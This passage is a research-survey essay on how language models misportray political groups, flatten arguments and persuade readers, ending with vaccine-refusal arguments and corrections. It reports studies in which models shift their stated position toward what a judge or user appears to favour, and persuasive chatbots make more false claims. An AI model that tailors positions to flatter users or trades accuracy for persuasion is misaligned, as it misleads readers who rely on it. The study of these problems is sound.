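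Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured how far models exaggerate the link between identity and opinion. They gave four models, the strongest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.6, the demographic profiles of real survey respondents and asked how each person would answer. They calculated how much of the variation in answers each characteristic explained. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but they explained 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, political views explain about 1.5% of the variation among real Americans and up to 67% in the models' answers. The larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one.

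A model can produce such a figure by exaggerating the differences between groups or by making the members of each group too alike. Suppose that liberals and conservatives are equally numerous, that their average confidence in banks differs by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and that answers within each group have a standard deviation of 1 point. Politics then explains 1.5% of the variation. If a model puts the averages 1 point apart and reduces the standard deviation to 0.35, politics explains 67%. Chen and colleagues present their result as the opposite of flattening, because the models exaggerate the differences between groups, but the models may well be making the members of each group too alike as well.

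The exaggeration seems to depend on which label the model is given. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) found that telling models a person's age, gender or student status made little difference to their moral judgments. Political labels have a much stronger effect, and they matter most when someone asks what the other side thinks.

An exaggerated portrayal of a group's views can still teach a reader something about that group. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, told GPT-4o to answer as a typical Republican or a typical Democrat, and scored its support for environmentally friendly consumption from 1 to 5. The Republican chatbot scored 3.08, against 3.73 for real Republicans, and the Democratic one scored 4.58, against 4.15 for real Democrats. Both were too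 extreme by about 0.6 standard deviations. However, Democrats' own guesses about Republicans were off by 1.49 standard deviations, so the chatbot was much more accurate than they were. Republicans' guesses about Democrats were off by only 0.24, which was more accurate than the chatbot. After ten minutes of conversation, members of both parties guessed more accurately, and Democrats improved more.

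Telling an assistant to be faithful to a "typical" proponent probably makes misportrayal worse, because it is easy to mistake the features that set a group apart for features most of its members share. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) found that models imitating American political users wrote hashtags such as #MAGA up to 10 to 15 times as often as real users did. Steelmanning avoids misportrayal if the assistant presents the argument as its own, since it then makes no claim about who believes it. Charitable reinterpretation can replace an insulting portrait with an equally inaccurate flattering one. Of the three norms, fidelity to what particular adherents have written helps most, and it is the only one under which misportrayal counts as a failure in itself.

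### The same few arguments for everyone

Wang and colleagues also found flattening, meaning that the models' answers varied less than those of people in the same group on nearly every measure. When they sorted each group's answers into five positions, such as five degrees of ideology, GPT-4 tended to use only three in 100 answers. The models often wrote as if all non-binary people had the same difficulty with others ignoring their pronouns, while one real participant said that it was "a bit complicated" and that they used both "he" and "they".

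The best evidence about contested questions comes from *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026). They collected 1,039 short essays people had written for 195 New York Times debates, put the same questions to five leading models from different developers, and chose one representative main argument per model. An argument counted as unique if no other essay from the same group in that debate made substantially the same one. By this standard, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'.

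In a debate over whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models produced the argument that people should keep up basic hygiene and relax about the rest. Two of the nine human writers argued this. Others wrote about advertising, religious purification, the need for better hand washing to prevent illness, or how ideas of hygiene differ between cultures.

More writers means more chances of a match, so Kim and colleagues compared equal-sized samples. If a group has n arguments and one of them matches d others, the chance that it has no match in a random sample of m is

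C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) ÷ C(n − 1, m − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The unique rate is the average of this chance over the whole group. If the two human writers who recommended moderation matched each other and nobody else, their argument would count as unique in C(7, 4) ÷ C(8, 4) = 35 ÷ 70, or half, of all samples of five. The five models' arguments all matched, so their rate for this debate was zero.

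The comparison somewhat favors the human writers. The newspaper invited its contributors, presumably in part because they would say different things, and nine random Americans might repeat each other more. Choosing one representative argument per model also discards each model's rarer answers. But these points are unlikely to explain the whole gap, which also appears in the supporting reasons. Among essays that defended the same main argument, 41.0% of the human writers' reasons were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. People tended to cite a particular case, such as Hurricane Sandy, or a specific measure, such as bicycle lanes separated from traffic. Models more often used abstract principles, hedges, and phrases like "research indicates" without naming any research.

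*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) examines which human answers models fail to produce. The researchers asked five open models for uses of a rope, lists of unrelated words and Harry Potter stories. They used a program to map each text to a point, with similar texts close together, and counted a human answer as covered if a model's answer was near it. The coverage score for Overton pluralism, by contrast, counts whole views. On average, the models covered 35% of the human rope uses, 39% of the word lists and 47% of the story passages. A second group of people, equal in number, covered nearly 90% on each task. The models fell furthest behind on unusual answers, those far from most others.

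Yet at least 94% of what the models wrote was close to something a person had written. If political arguments follow the same pattern as uses for a rope, a model's paragraphs about gun owners could all pass a recognition test and still leave out the reasons that only some gun owners give. The study doesn't show that political arguments follow this pattern, because none of its tasks involved a contested view, and its largest model was small by current standards.

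It is easy to overstate how alike models' answers are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models repeat themselves and one another, and said, for example, that their metaphors about time fell into just two clusters. When Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river, but the rest used many different images rather than forming a second cluster. They also objected to calling two answers alike whenever their similarity score passes 0.8, because answers to the same prompt can share that much wording and format while expressing different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas passed that threshold. The original study's pairs passed two to three times as often, so some sameness remained. The original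 study had no human answers for comparison, but Kim and colleagues' study does.

An assistant can reasonably give different users the same answer. If two users ask why gun owners oppose licensing, both should hear about the concern that it would give the government a list of gun owners. Repeating an answer does harm when it omits reasons that many adherents hold, or when thousands of users ask for a speech or a letter to a newspaper and all get the same argument. A legislator who reads those letters will think that opponents of a bill have only one objection.

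Steelmanning adds to this harm because it means presenting the best argument for each view, and few arguments could count as the best. It also tends to pull every side towards the same educated style. A farmer may oppose gun laws because the sheriff takes 40 minutes to reach his house, which a steelman would probably turn into a sentence about response times in rural areas. This makes the point more general but loses what made it convincing to him. Charitable reinterpretation has a similar effect, since the reasons it changes most are often the unusual ones. Fidelity helps only if the assistant represents the range of a view's adherents, because an account of the average adherent leaves out the differences between them.

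Training may push models toward common arguments. Kim and colleagues gave essays to six automatic evaluators, including two trained on human preferences. All six preferred essays with common arguments to essays with unique ones, in 59% to 75% of debates. When a person and a model made the same main argument, five of the six preferred the model's essay at least 89% of the time. A developer who uses such evaluators to improve a model's answers will reward the arguments the model already repeats.

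### Better arguments for one side

A model that can give the arguments for both sides can still argue one side better. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether this depends on which side the model itself favours. They asked four models about 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions, five times each and then in different words. They kept the 145 on which every model answered consistently, treating those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated one another for three rounds per question. In the main comparison, each model argued both sides, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner.

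All four models did better when they argued for the side they favoured, whether they faced an opponent or only a judge's questions. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments that the same model had written for each side, it more often picked the argument for the side the model did *not* favour as clearer and more relevant. Arguments for that side also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more.

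Carro and colleagues tentatively compare this to human lying, which takes more effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories. The models' higher win rate on their favoured sides has a simpler explanation. When different models debated the same question, Haiku chose the same side about 85% of the time, whichever model argued for it. If Haiku leaned the same way as the debaters, which is likely given how similar models' answers are, a model would win more often on its favoured side even if it argued no better there. Some of the favoured sides may also have been easier to defend. No people judged the debates, so it is unclear whether a human reader would notice either difference.

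The split matters to a developer who wants equally strong cases for each side, because counting debate wins would suggest that the model makes a weaker case for views it disagrees with, while grading for clarity and evidence would suggest that it makes a stronger one. Anthropic's grader compares the depth and evidence of paired answers, so it is closer to the second method.

Models can also argue for one side more often than people do. In the New York Times debates with two clear sides, 56.1% of the models' default essays supported the proposition, compared with 49.7% of the human ones. When Kim and colleagues asked for a varied set of essays, the models' share fell to 49.6%. The models' essays were still less likely to take a strong position, with 66.4% doing so compared with 76.1% of those by people.

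Steelmanning is the most misleading approach when a model argues one side better than the other, because the reader expects the strongest case for both. Reporting views as their proponents state them reduces the problem. If a model accurately reports the Vatican's comparison of euthanasia with slavery, the argument is as strong as the Vatican made it, whatever the model's leanings, though those leanings can still affect which proponents it reports. Charitable reinterpretation may introduce a new inequality, since the model has to decide which statements need softening and will probably find more of them on the side it disagrees with.

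### Answers that follow the user's wording

Before some of the debates, Carro and colleagues described the judge as someone likely to disagree with the model, then let the model choose a side. The models often switched to the side the judge was supposed to favour, but they rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. Users signal their own views all the time through the words they choose.

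*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of those words with the POLI-SHIFT dataset, which covers ten topics, including abortion, gun control and climate policy, in the United States, Britain and Australia. Its paired questions ask the same thing in the vocabulary of opposite sides, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The researchers put each question to ten models in multiple-choice and open-ended form, and scored the position in each answer from 1 to 5. This table shows how often the two wordings led a model to support opposite sides.

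| Models | Multiple choice | Free text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Three closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

Reversal rates differ widely between models. In multiple choice, GPT-6 Luna had a rate of 20.9% and accounted for nearly all the closed models' reversals, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stayed below 1%. Free text is closer to what users see, but the open-weight models' rate there depends on the grader, ranging from 7.8% to 20.5% when each of three grading models was used alone.

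Most shifts were too small to reverse an answer. Contested terms moved the ten models' positions by an average of 0.74 points, always towards the side that uses those terms. Gaza and gun control produced the largest shifts, and immigration the smallest. Questions with a built-in assumption, such as that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy, moved positions by 1.14 points. The 1.14 figure is harder to interpret because the two questions raise different considerations, and a sensible person could agree that immigration does both.

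The researchers also told the models about the user. Race, gender, age and education made little difference to the answers, but stated politics mattered much more. The gap between the answers given to liberals and to conservatives ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. The researchers left Gemini out of this comparison because it gave usable answers to only 59% of these prompts, and it failed more often when the user was conservative.

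POLI-SHIFT measures the position a model takes, although under Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules a model should usually take none. It does not test whether a model's account of what gun owners believe changes when the user writes "gun safety" instead of "gun control". Such a change would be a worse failure, because the correct account does not depend on who is asking. Under a fidelity standard, developers can check for it by asking for the same group's reasons in several wordings and treating any difference in substance as an error.

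Steelmanning makes the drift harder to detect. The strongest argument against euthanasia for a churchgoer may differ from the strongest one for an atheist, so an assistant can have a good reason to change its answer when it learns who is reading. A developer cannot easily tell this from flattery. Generous reading helps if the assistant answers the question behind a loaded phrase, but hurts if it accepts the phrase's assumption to be agreeable. Using proponents' own terms, such as "unborn child", also carries a risk, because they are the kind of signal that changed the models' answers in this study. An assistant that uses these terms should attribute them to the proponents and use plainer words when it speaks for itself.

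### Remedies that researchers have tested

The easiest remedies change the prompt or a setting, and they help only partly. Wang and colleagues found that giving a model a name such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man", usually brought its answers closer to what Black participants wrote. Names helped less for White men and women, and they don't help a developer who wants a vegan's reasons, because a name does not reveal a diet. Wang and colleagues also raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, but GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers were as varied as people's. In Yang and colleagues' study, a higher temperature raised coverage of rope uses from 21% to 50%, but more of the answers resembled nothing a person had suggested.

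Asking for variety works better. When Kim and colleagues told models to vary their claims and reasons as widely as possible, a typical model produced about half of the distinct main arguments that people had made. Pooling all five models raised this to 73.9%. The pooled arguments included 98.1% of those made by several writers but only 67.8% of those made by a single writer. Depending on the model, between 40% and 52% of the new arguments matched nothing in the human essays. Some of these may be good arguments, and a user who is brainstorming will welcome them, but an assistant that attributed them to opponents of a bill would be making up those opponents' views.

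One remedy for invented reasons is to give the model something that proponents wrote. Kim and colleagues tried a limited version of this. They gave a model a real writer's main argument, tone and a short biography, and asked for an essay from that writer's perspective. The model kept to the assigned position but supported it with familiar reasons. When one model wrote on behalf of different people who shared a main argument, 18.4% of its supporting reasons were unique, compared with 41.0% for the people themselves and 22.9% from simply asking for variety.

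The models may have needed people's reasons, which the researchers deliberately withheld. A model that can read the farmer's whole letter does not have to guess why he opposes the law. But the kind of material a developer supplies matters as much as the amount. *Generative Exaggeration* concludes that models given partisan material reproduce its most prominent patterns without working out the ideology behind them. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), models given full political profiles exaggerated the hostility between the parties, while models given stripped-down profiles understated it. No version matched all three human benchmarks. Proponents' arguments are therefore probably safer to supply than their slogans, party labels or biographies.

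A model can try to avoid flattening by presenting several factions, but it first has to tell them apart. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) tested this on arguments from a debating site, rewritten in the style of Reddit discussions. Models counted more distinct viewpoints than there were, and misread passages in which a writer concedes a point before disagreeing. An assistant could easily split one faction into two, or mistake a gun owner who grants that some checks are reasonable for a supporter of licensing. Listing the factions also does not show how large they are. In a study of book reviews, *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) found that even models that mentioned every topic at least once did not mention the topics in the same proportions as human reviewers.

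Chen and colleagues partly corrected the wrong proportions by asking models what share of people would choose each answer, instead of asking them to answer as one person. The overall spread of answers came much closer to the real one, especially for Americans. The models still exaggerated the differences between groups, so this method improves estimates of how many people hold a view more than estimates of how many conservatives do.

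On both questions, real data did better than models imitating people. Chen and colleagues built a simple table of the answers that people with given characteristics usually choose, and used it to predict other people's answers. For American attitudes, no model beat the table. For questions about values in 63 countries, the table predicted about 39% of answers correctly, and the models between 17% and 28%. An assistant that wants to say how many Catholics accept contraception should look for a survey before relying on its own impression.

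## Whether presenting a strong case persuades the reader

An assistant that presents a view well may also persuade people of it. A user who asks for the best case against a carbon tax may only want to understand the tax's opponents, but end up less sure the tax is a good idea. Small effects add up when many people use the same assistant. Suppose a million voters read an assistant's cases for and against a ballot measure, and the case for it converts 3% of them while the case against it converts 2%. The measure gains a net 10,000 supporters because one side's case was slightly better. Models do not argue equally well for every side, so this could happen without anyone intending it.

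In most experiments on this question, researchers tell the models to persuade people. These experiments are weaker evidence about a model that writes a speech at a user's request, and weaker still about a model that gives a balanced answer.

### Models told to persuade

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans discuss the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the chatbot to be polite, rely on facts and adapt its arguments to the participant's political preferences. Participants rated their preference between the two candidates on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after three rounds of messages. Polskie Radio reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump one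 moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. About a third of the effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025) published with the study.

Lin and colleagues found larger effects elsewhere. Before Canada's 2025 election, the share of participants who said they would vote for Mark Carney rose by 5 points after they talked to a chatbot that supported him. In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs moved support by more than 10 points. Opinions probably move more easily when people have thought less about the question, though these experiments differed in other ways too.

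The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. On average, a conversation raised their agreement with the model's position by 9.4 points out of 100. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained among people who had talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

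*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared how much chatbots and a real campaign video raised support for letting immigrants who are in the country illegally pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. But the video lasted a minute at most, while the typical chatbot wrote over 600 words and answered the participant's replies. Some of the chatbots' advantage may come from having more time.

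In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues assigned each participant a chatbot that argued against the participant's position on either these fees or a $15 minimum wage. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

| Model | Arguing for the policy | Arguing against the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 20.9 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 20.7 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | 16.9 | 7.9 |

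All four models were roughly twice as persuasive when they argued for the policy, which on both issues was the more Democratic position. This looks like the imbalance in the ballot measure example, but much larger. However, the two columns describe different people, since supporters heard only the case against the policy and opponents heard only the case for it. The opponents may have been easier to persuade, and two issues are too few to establish a general pattern.

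### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight persuasion strategies. The most persuasive was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. It also made the models less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 78% of its checkable claims with the other strategies, but only 62% with this one.

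The researchers also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points and make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average chatbot in the study made between five and six claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A user would therefore hear about seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one from the average chatbot.

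The models' persuasiveness does not seem to come from their false claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers also trained some models on earlier conversations that had worked well, which made the models more accurate but no more persuasive. The errors may therefore be a by-product of making many claims quickly. If so, an assistant that checked its facts could still write a strong steelman.

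How much facts help is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues used the same instruction to use facts and found no overall benefit. The instruction made Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points. In Canada, Lin and colleagues barred some chatbots from using facts. This reduced the gain in votes for Pierre Poilievre, Carney's Conservative opponent, from 7.2 points to 2.5, but had no clear effect on the gain for Carney.

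Accuracy can also differ between sides. Vargiu and Nai point out that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims across the countries and models that Lin and colleagues tested, despite instructions to stay truthful. An assistant that wrote a steelman for each candidate might have the same problem. If so, it would misinform readers who did not check its claims, and readers who did check might blame the candidate's supporters for the model's errors.

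### One-sided texts

A request for one side's case usually produces a text to read, such as a speech or a leaflet. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, tested such texts on 4,829 Americans in late 2022, using OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Reading a model's message raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.6 points out of 100, and support for a ban on assault weapons by 1.8. Messages written by ordinary people had about the same effect, raising support by 3.4 and 2.4 points. In the assault weapons study, 94% of those who read a model's message thought a human had written it.

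Newer models appear to write more persuasive texts, and a short text can have much of the effect of a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points (41%) more than a 200-word message from the same model, which implies that the message alone moved them about 7 points. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

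However, the readers in these experiments had not asked for the text. The researchers chose the side and told the model to persuade. Someone who asks for a speech against a bill knows that it will be one-sided and probably opposes the bill already, so the speech may not change their mind much. The people who hear the speech are in much the same position as Bai and colleagues' readers. Users who ask for the best case against their own view might be unusually open to it or unusually critical, and these experiments cannot show which.

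### Balanced answers and ordinary conversation

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared one-sided, ordinary and balanced conversations in a single experiment. They first asked 43 models the kinds of questions that voters, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices decide. Models that looked moderate overall often gave strongly liberal answers on some topics and more conservative ones on others. A model's overall leaning is therefore a poor guide to how it might shift a user's views on a particular topic.

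The researchers then recruited 1,523 Americans to consider proposals on gun control, immigration, police and taxes. For each topic, they randomly decided whether a participant would first talk to a model for three minutes, and which instructions the model would have. Some models were told to argue for one side, and another was told to present both. Others, chosen because they leaned strongly to one side on that topic, were told only to stay on the subject. Participants could not see the instructions.

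Models instructed to argue for a side moved people 10.6 percentage points further towards it than uninstructed models did. The uninstructed models, which are closest to how an assistant answers by default, did not detectably move people towards the models' own positions. Talking to the balanced model had no detectable effect compared with having no conversation.

This is good evidence that instructions matter much more than a model's leanings, but it does not show that ordinary answers have no influence. The researchers decided in advance on the smallest effect they would consider meaningful, which works out at between 5 and 6 points in either direction on a question that divides people evenly. The results rule out an effect that large, but not one of about 2 points. Aldahoul and colleagues cite studies in which campaign advertisements moved votes by between 0.7 and 2.3 points, so an ordinary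 conversation could be about as influential as an advertisement without this experiment detecting it. The result for the balanced model is even less precise, and does not rule out a shift of about 5 points either way.

The experiment also measured only net movement. If a balanced conversation persuaded 50 people to support a gun law and another 50 to oppose it, the result would be zero. A developer might want a balanced answer to produce no net movement, but this outcome is very different from changing nobody's mind.

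Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, found signs that ordinary conversations with AI models change people's minds. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models. Most discussed policy proposals, such as paying every adult $1,000 a month, while a control group discussed travel. The researchers presented the model as a discussion partner and gave it no side to argue. About 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On political questions, the typical answer moved by about 1 point on a scale from 0 to 10, though some of that is because people rarely answer the same question identically twice.

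Hewitt and colleagues compared these changes with the results of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts who disagree. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after conversations with a model. The control group showed no such pattern. Unlike the polls, however, the conversations did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. The researchers suggest that models may agree too readily with what the user already thinks, but they did not test this.

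The two studies are compatible. Aldahoul and colleagues checked whether people's views moved towards the model's own position, while Hewitt and colleagues checked whether they moved at all. An ordinary conversation may lead people to reconsider a proposal without moving them towards the model's position.

### Whether a steelman persuades more than a faithful account

None of these experiments compared a faithful account of a view with a steelman of it. Hackenburg and colleagues came closest, because one of the eight strategies they tested was moral reframing, which means arguing for a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, much as a steelman built on the reader's premises does. Moral reframing persuaded people less than the simple instruction to be persuasive, so developers should not assume that a steelman will persuade readers more than the reasons adherents give. But this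 is weak evidence, because the models may have reframed the arguments badly, and the simple instruction did not ask for adherents' reasons either.

Researchers could easily test this directly by showing secular readers one of three texts: the Catholic argument that life is a gift held in trust, the argument that legal safeguards are weak, or an unrelated passage. They would then measure the readers' opinions about euthanasia and ask them to predict what Catholics would say about a patient who is lucid and under no pressure. The argument about safeguards might change readers' opinions more than the Catholic argument does, but leave them less able to predict what Catholics would say.

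It would take about 1,300 readers per text to reliably detect a difference of 1 point out of 100, judging by how much answers varied in Bai and colleagues' study of assault weapons.

### Why zero influence is the wrong target

Good arguments should change minds. If the resident who leans towards a nuclear power station learns that the same money would buy more clean electricity elsewhere, and votes no as a result, the assistant has done its job. Argyle, in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, describes an ideal in which voters and policymakers consider the evidence for a range of views and change their opinions accordingly. She adds that this works only if people can get reliable information about many positions. Stray pointed out that a model trained to have no influence would have to withhold some of that information.

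Hewitt and colleagues would judge influence by the process that produces it. People who disagree about a $1,000 monthly payment may still agree that a deliberative poll is a fair way to form an opinion about it. If conversations with a model shift opinions in the same direction as such polls do, that is some reason to think the influence is legitimate.

The comparison has limits, some of which the researchers point out. Someone has to choose the reading material for a deliberative poll, and its results go out of date as circumstances change. A model could also produce the same average shift by flattery or pressure, so the researchers advise against training models to match the polls. There may be no poll to compare with on a question such as abortion, and even if there were, a shift in one direction would not show that people's values had improved.

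A more practical test for a single answer is whether the reader would still be persuaded after reading the best reply and having any false claims corrected. Suppose a steelman persuades a reader to oppose a gun law. If she would still oppose the law after that, the steelman gave her a good reason. If she would change back, it persuaded her only because of what it left out or got wrong.

### Informing and steering

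Whether an answer informs or steers the reader depends largely on who chose the side it argues. A user who asks for the case against a wealth tax has chosen the side, but if they ask whether the tax is a good idea and get only the case against it, the model or its developer has chosen for them. The clearest example of steering is Aldahoul and colleagues' one-sided condition, in which participants saw what looked like an ordinary chat. The developers' rules against unsolicited opinions address this problem, but they do not apply to a company that builds its own campaign chatbot on someone else's model.

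The reader should also be able to see the other side. An assistant need not attach a rebuttal to every speech, because the user may have good reason to want only the speech, but it can offer the other case in a sentence. Mentioning drawbacks may also reduce an argument's influence. Chen and colleagues found that people changed their opinions less in conversations where the chatbot acknowledged more uncertainty or trade-offs. This is only a correlation, and a chatbot may hedge more when the person is already resisting.

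Labelling a text as advocacy warns readers, but it does not remove the text's persuasive effect. Participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but it still shifted their views.

A warning can also make people resist arguments they ought to accept. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct 2,144 people's misconceptions about economic policy. Telling participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced its persuasiveness by 28%. ChatGPT was arguing for the consensus among academic economists, so the warning made participants less receptive to expert opinion. A label should therefore describe the text, as in "This is the case against the tax," rather than cast doubt on everything the model writes.

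Labels also don't reach some of the people who need them. A user who asks for a leaflet knows a model wrote it to support one side, but the neighbours who find it in their letterboxes may not. Vargiu and Nai expect campaign rules will need to require disclosure when people are talking to an AI and to limit the use of AI for political outreach. Such rules would have to apply to campaigns as well as developers.

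### A menu of labelled perspectives

Fisher and colleagues' ways of approximating neutrality include labelling a slanted answer and offering people several models with different leanings. An assistant could combine these ideas by offering a menu of perspectives within one conversation. A user who asked whether euthanasia should be legal might get these choices:

- The Catholic case against it, in the Church's own terms
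- The case against it from weak safeguards, which does not depend on religion
- The case for it from patients' right to choose
- The case for it from preventing suffering

A menu like this makes one-sided reading a deliberate choice. It also eases the conflict between fidelity and strength, because the assistant can label each item as a group's own reasons or as an argument it considers strong. The hospice nurse with a devout patient would choose the first item, and a voter might read all four.

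The main danger is that people will open only the case they already agree with, and so get a one-sided answer from an assistant that appears balanced. Putting a short balanced answer before the menu would reduce this risk, and Stray and colleagues' results suggest that it would lower approval only slightly.

The assistant also has to decide which views and arguments to list. Readers may take the list as complete, although models often leave out views that people hold. Listing three arguments against euthanasia and one in favour would suggest that the case against it is stronger, even if two of the three largely repeat each other. The order matters too, since many people will probably read only the first item.

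A menu can also hide differences in quality, because a reader who opens only one item has nothing to compare it with. When both cases appear in one answer, the reader can see, for example, that one has three good reasons and the other has a vague appeal to tradition. Developers who use a menu would therefore still have to test whether opposing items are equally accurate and well argued.

None of the experiments above tested a menu, so its effect on opinions is unknown. A menu would suit a user researching a difficult vote better than one who wants a quick answer from a voice assistant, because listening to four options could take longer than hearing a short account of both sides.

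## Views that rest on false claims or call for harm

A label such as "in the Church's own terms" works for the belief that life is a gift from God, because no evidence could show that belief to be false. It is much less adequate for the false claim that Covid-19 vaccines change people's DNA. Some opponents of vaccination make this claim, so a faithful account of their view may have to include it, and a reader may come away believing it. A steelman drops the claim, which can make the view look better founded than it is. A charitable reinterpretation replaces the claim with something more sensible and presents that as what opponents meant. Choosing the wrong version will make readers misunderstand the people who hold the view in either case, but with vaccines it may also lead them to make a bad medical decision.

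### Opposition to Covid-19 vaccination

Opposition to vaccination covers at least two positions. Some people refuse a vaccine or advise others to refuse it. Others, including many who are vaccinated, object only to mandates, such as a rule that hospital staff must be vaccinated or lose their jobs. Refusal usually rests on claims about what the vaccine does, while objections to mandates rest more on values.

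In the US Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey, unvaccinated adults often said they worried about side effects, distrusted the vaccines or the government, or did not think they needed a vaccine. This table lists some common reasons, the evidence on each, and the best argument consistent with that evidence.

| Reason opponents give | What the evidence supports | Strongest defensible argument |
|---|---|---|
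| "The side effects are dangerous." | Serious side effects are rare. Heart inflammation after mRNA vaccines mostly affected young men. | A healthy young man had less to gain than an older person and ran more of this risk. |
| "They rushed it." | Large trials came first, but they could not reveal very rare or long-term effects. | In early 2021, someone at low risk had some reason to wait for more data. |
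| "You can still catch Covid." | Protection against infection faded within months. Protection against severe illness lasted longer. | It is harder to justify compulsion as a way to protect other people. |
| "It changes your DNA." | It does not. | None |
| "I decide what goes into my body." | This is a value, so evidence cannot settle it. | The state needs a very strong reason to compel a medical procedure. |

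A steelman built from the last column would be a respectable case against compulsion, and perhaps for caution among healthy young men, but it would give a 70-year-old no good reason to refuse. It would narrow the conclusion as well as change the reasons, whereas the steelman of religious opposition to euthanasia changed only the reasons. A reader who saw only this steelman might think that most people who refused had weighed their risks by age and sex. A 70-year-old might even take it as support for refusing.

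Some vaccine opponents mainly object to being ordered around, and someone reinterpreting their view charitably might attribute that motive to all of them. A nurse who believed this would prepare to talk about freedom and be unprepared for a patient who thinks the vaccine will make her infertile.

### Combining attribution with correction

An assistant that a user asks why people refuse the vaccine could answer like this:

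Many people who refuse Covid-19 vaccines worry about side effects or distrust the companies and governments behind them. Serious side effects do happen, though rarely. The best known is heart inflammation, which mostly affects young men. Some opponents also say, falsely, that mRNA vaccines change a person's DNA. DNA sits in the cell's nucleus, while the vaccine's mRNA works outside it and then breaks down. Others hold that people should decide what goes into their own bodies, whatever the risks.

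The words "opponents say" attribute the claim without showing whether it is true, so the correction comes straight after it. The correction gives a reason, which is more useful to a doubtful reader than the word "debunked". The answer also includes what is right in the worry about side effects. The last sentence has no correction because it contains no error.

An answer that opened with microchips would caricature opponents even if it quoted real ones, for the same reason that Aikin and Casey's weak man is unfair to locavores. An assistant should mention a bizarre claim if it is common or the user asks about it, and say roughly how common it is if a survey has measured this.

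Mill distrusted teachers who present an opposing case with refutations attached, and this answer does something similar. But he treats questions of fact a little differently. In *On Liberty*, he writes that even in natural science, another explanation of the same facts is always possible, and someone has to show why it cannot be the true one. His examples are an Earth-centred solar system and phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought escaped from things as they burned. By this reasoning, a student learning about vaccines should hear the claim about DNA and learn why it is false.

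Opponents can still check such an answer. A developer could ask them whether it gives their reasons and, separately, what they think of the corrections. A woman who believes the claim about DNA will reject the correction, but she can say whether the answer states her reason accurately. The attribution also has to be true. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tells Claude to avoid persuasive content that attributes invented quotes to real public figures. Inventing a typical opponent's words and presenting them as a real person's would be just as misleading.

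Corrections don't fit naturally into a speech against compulsory vaccination. The assistant can write the speech using the defensible arguments, leave out the claim about DNA, and tell the user separately what it left out and why.

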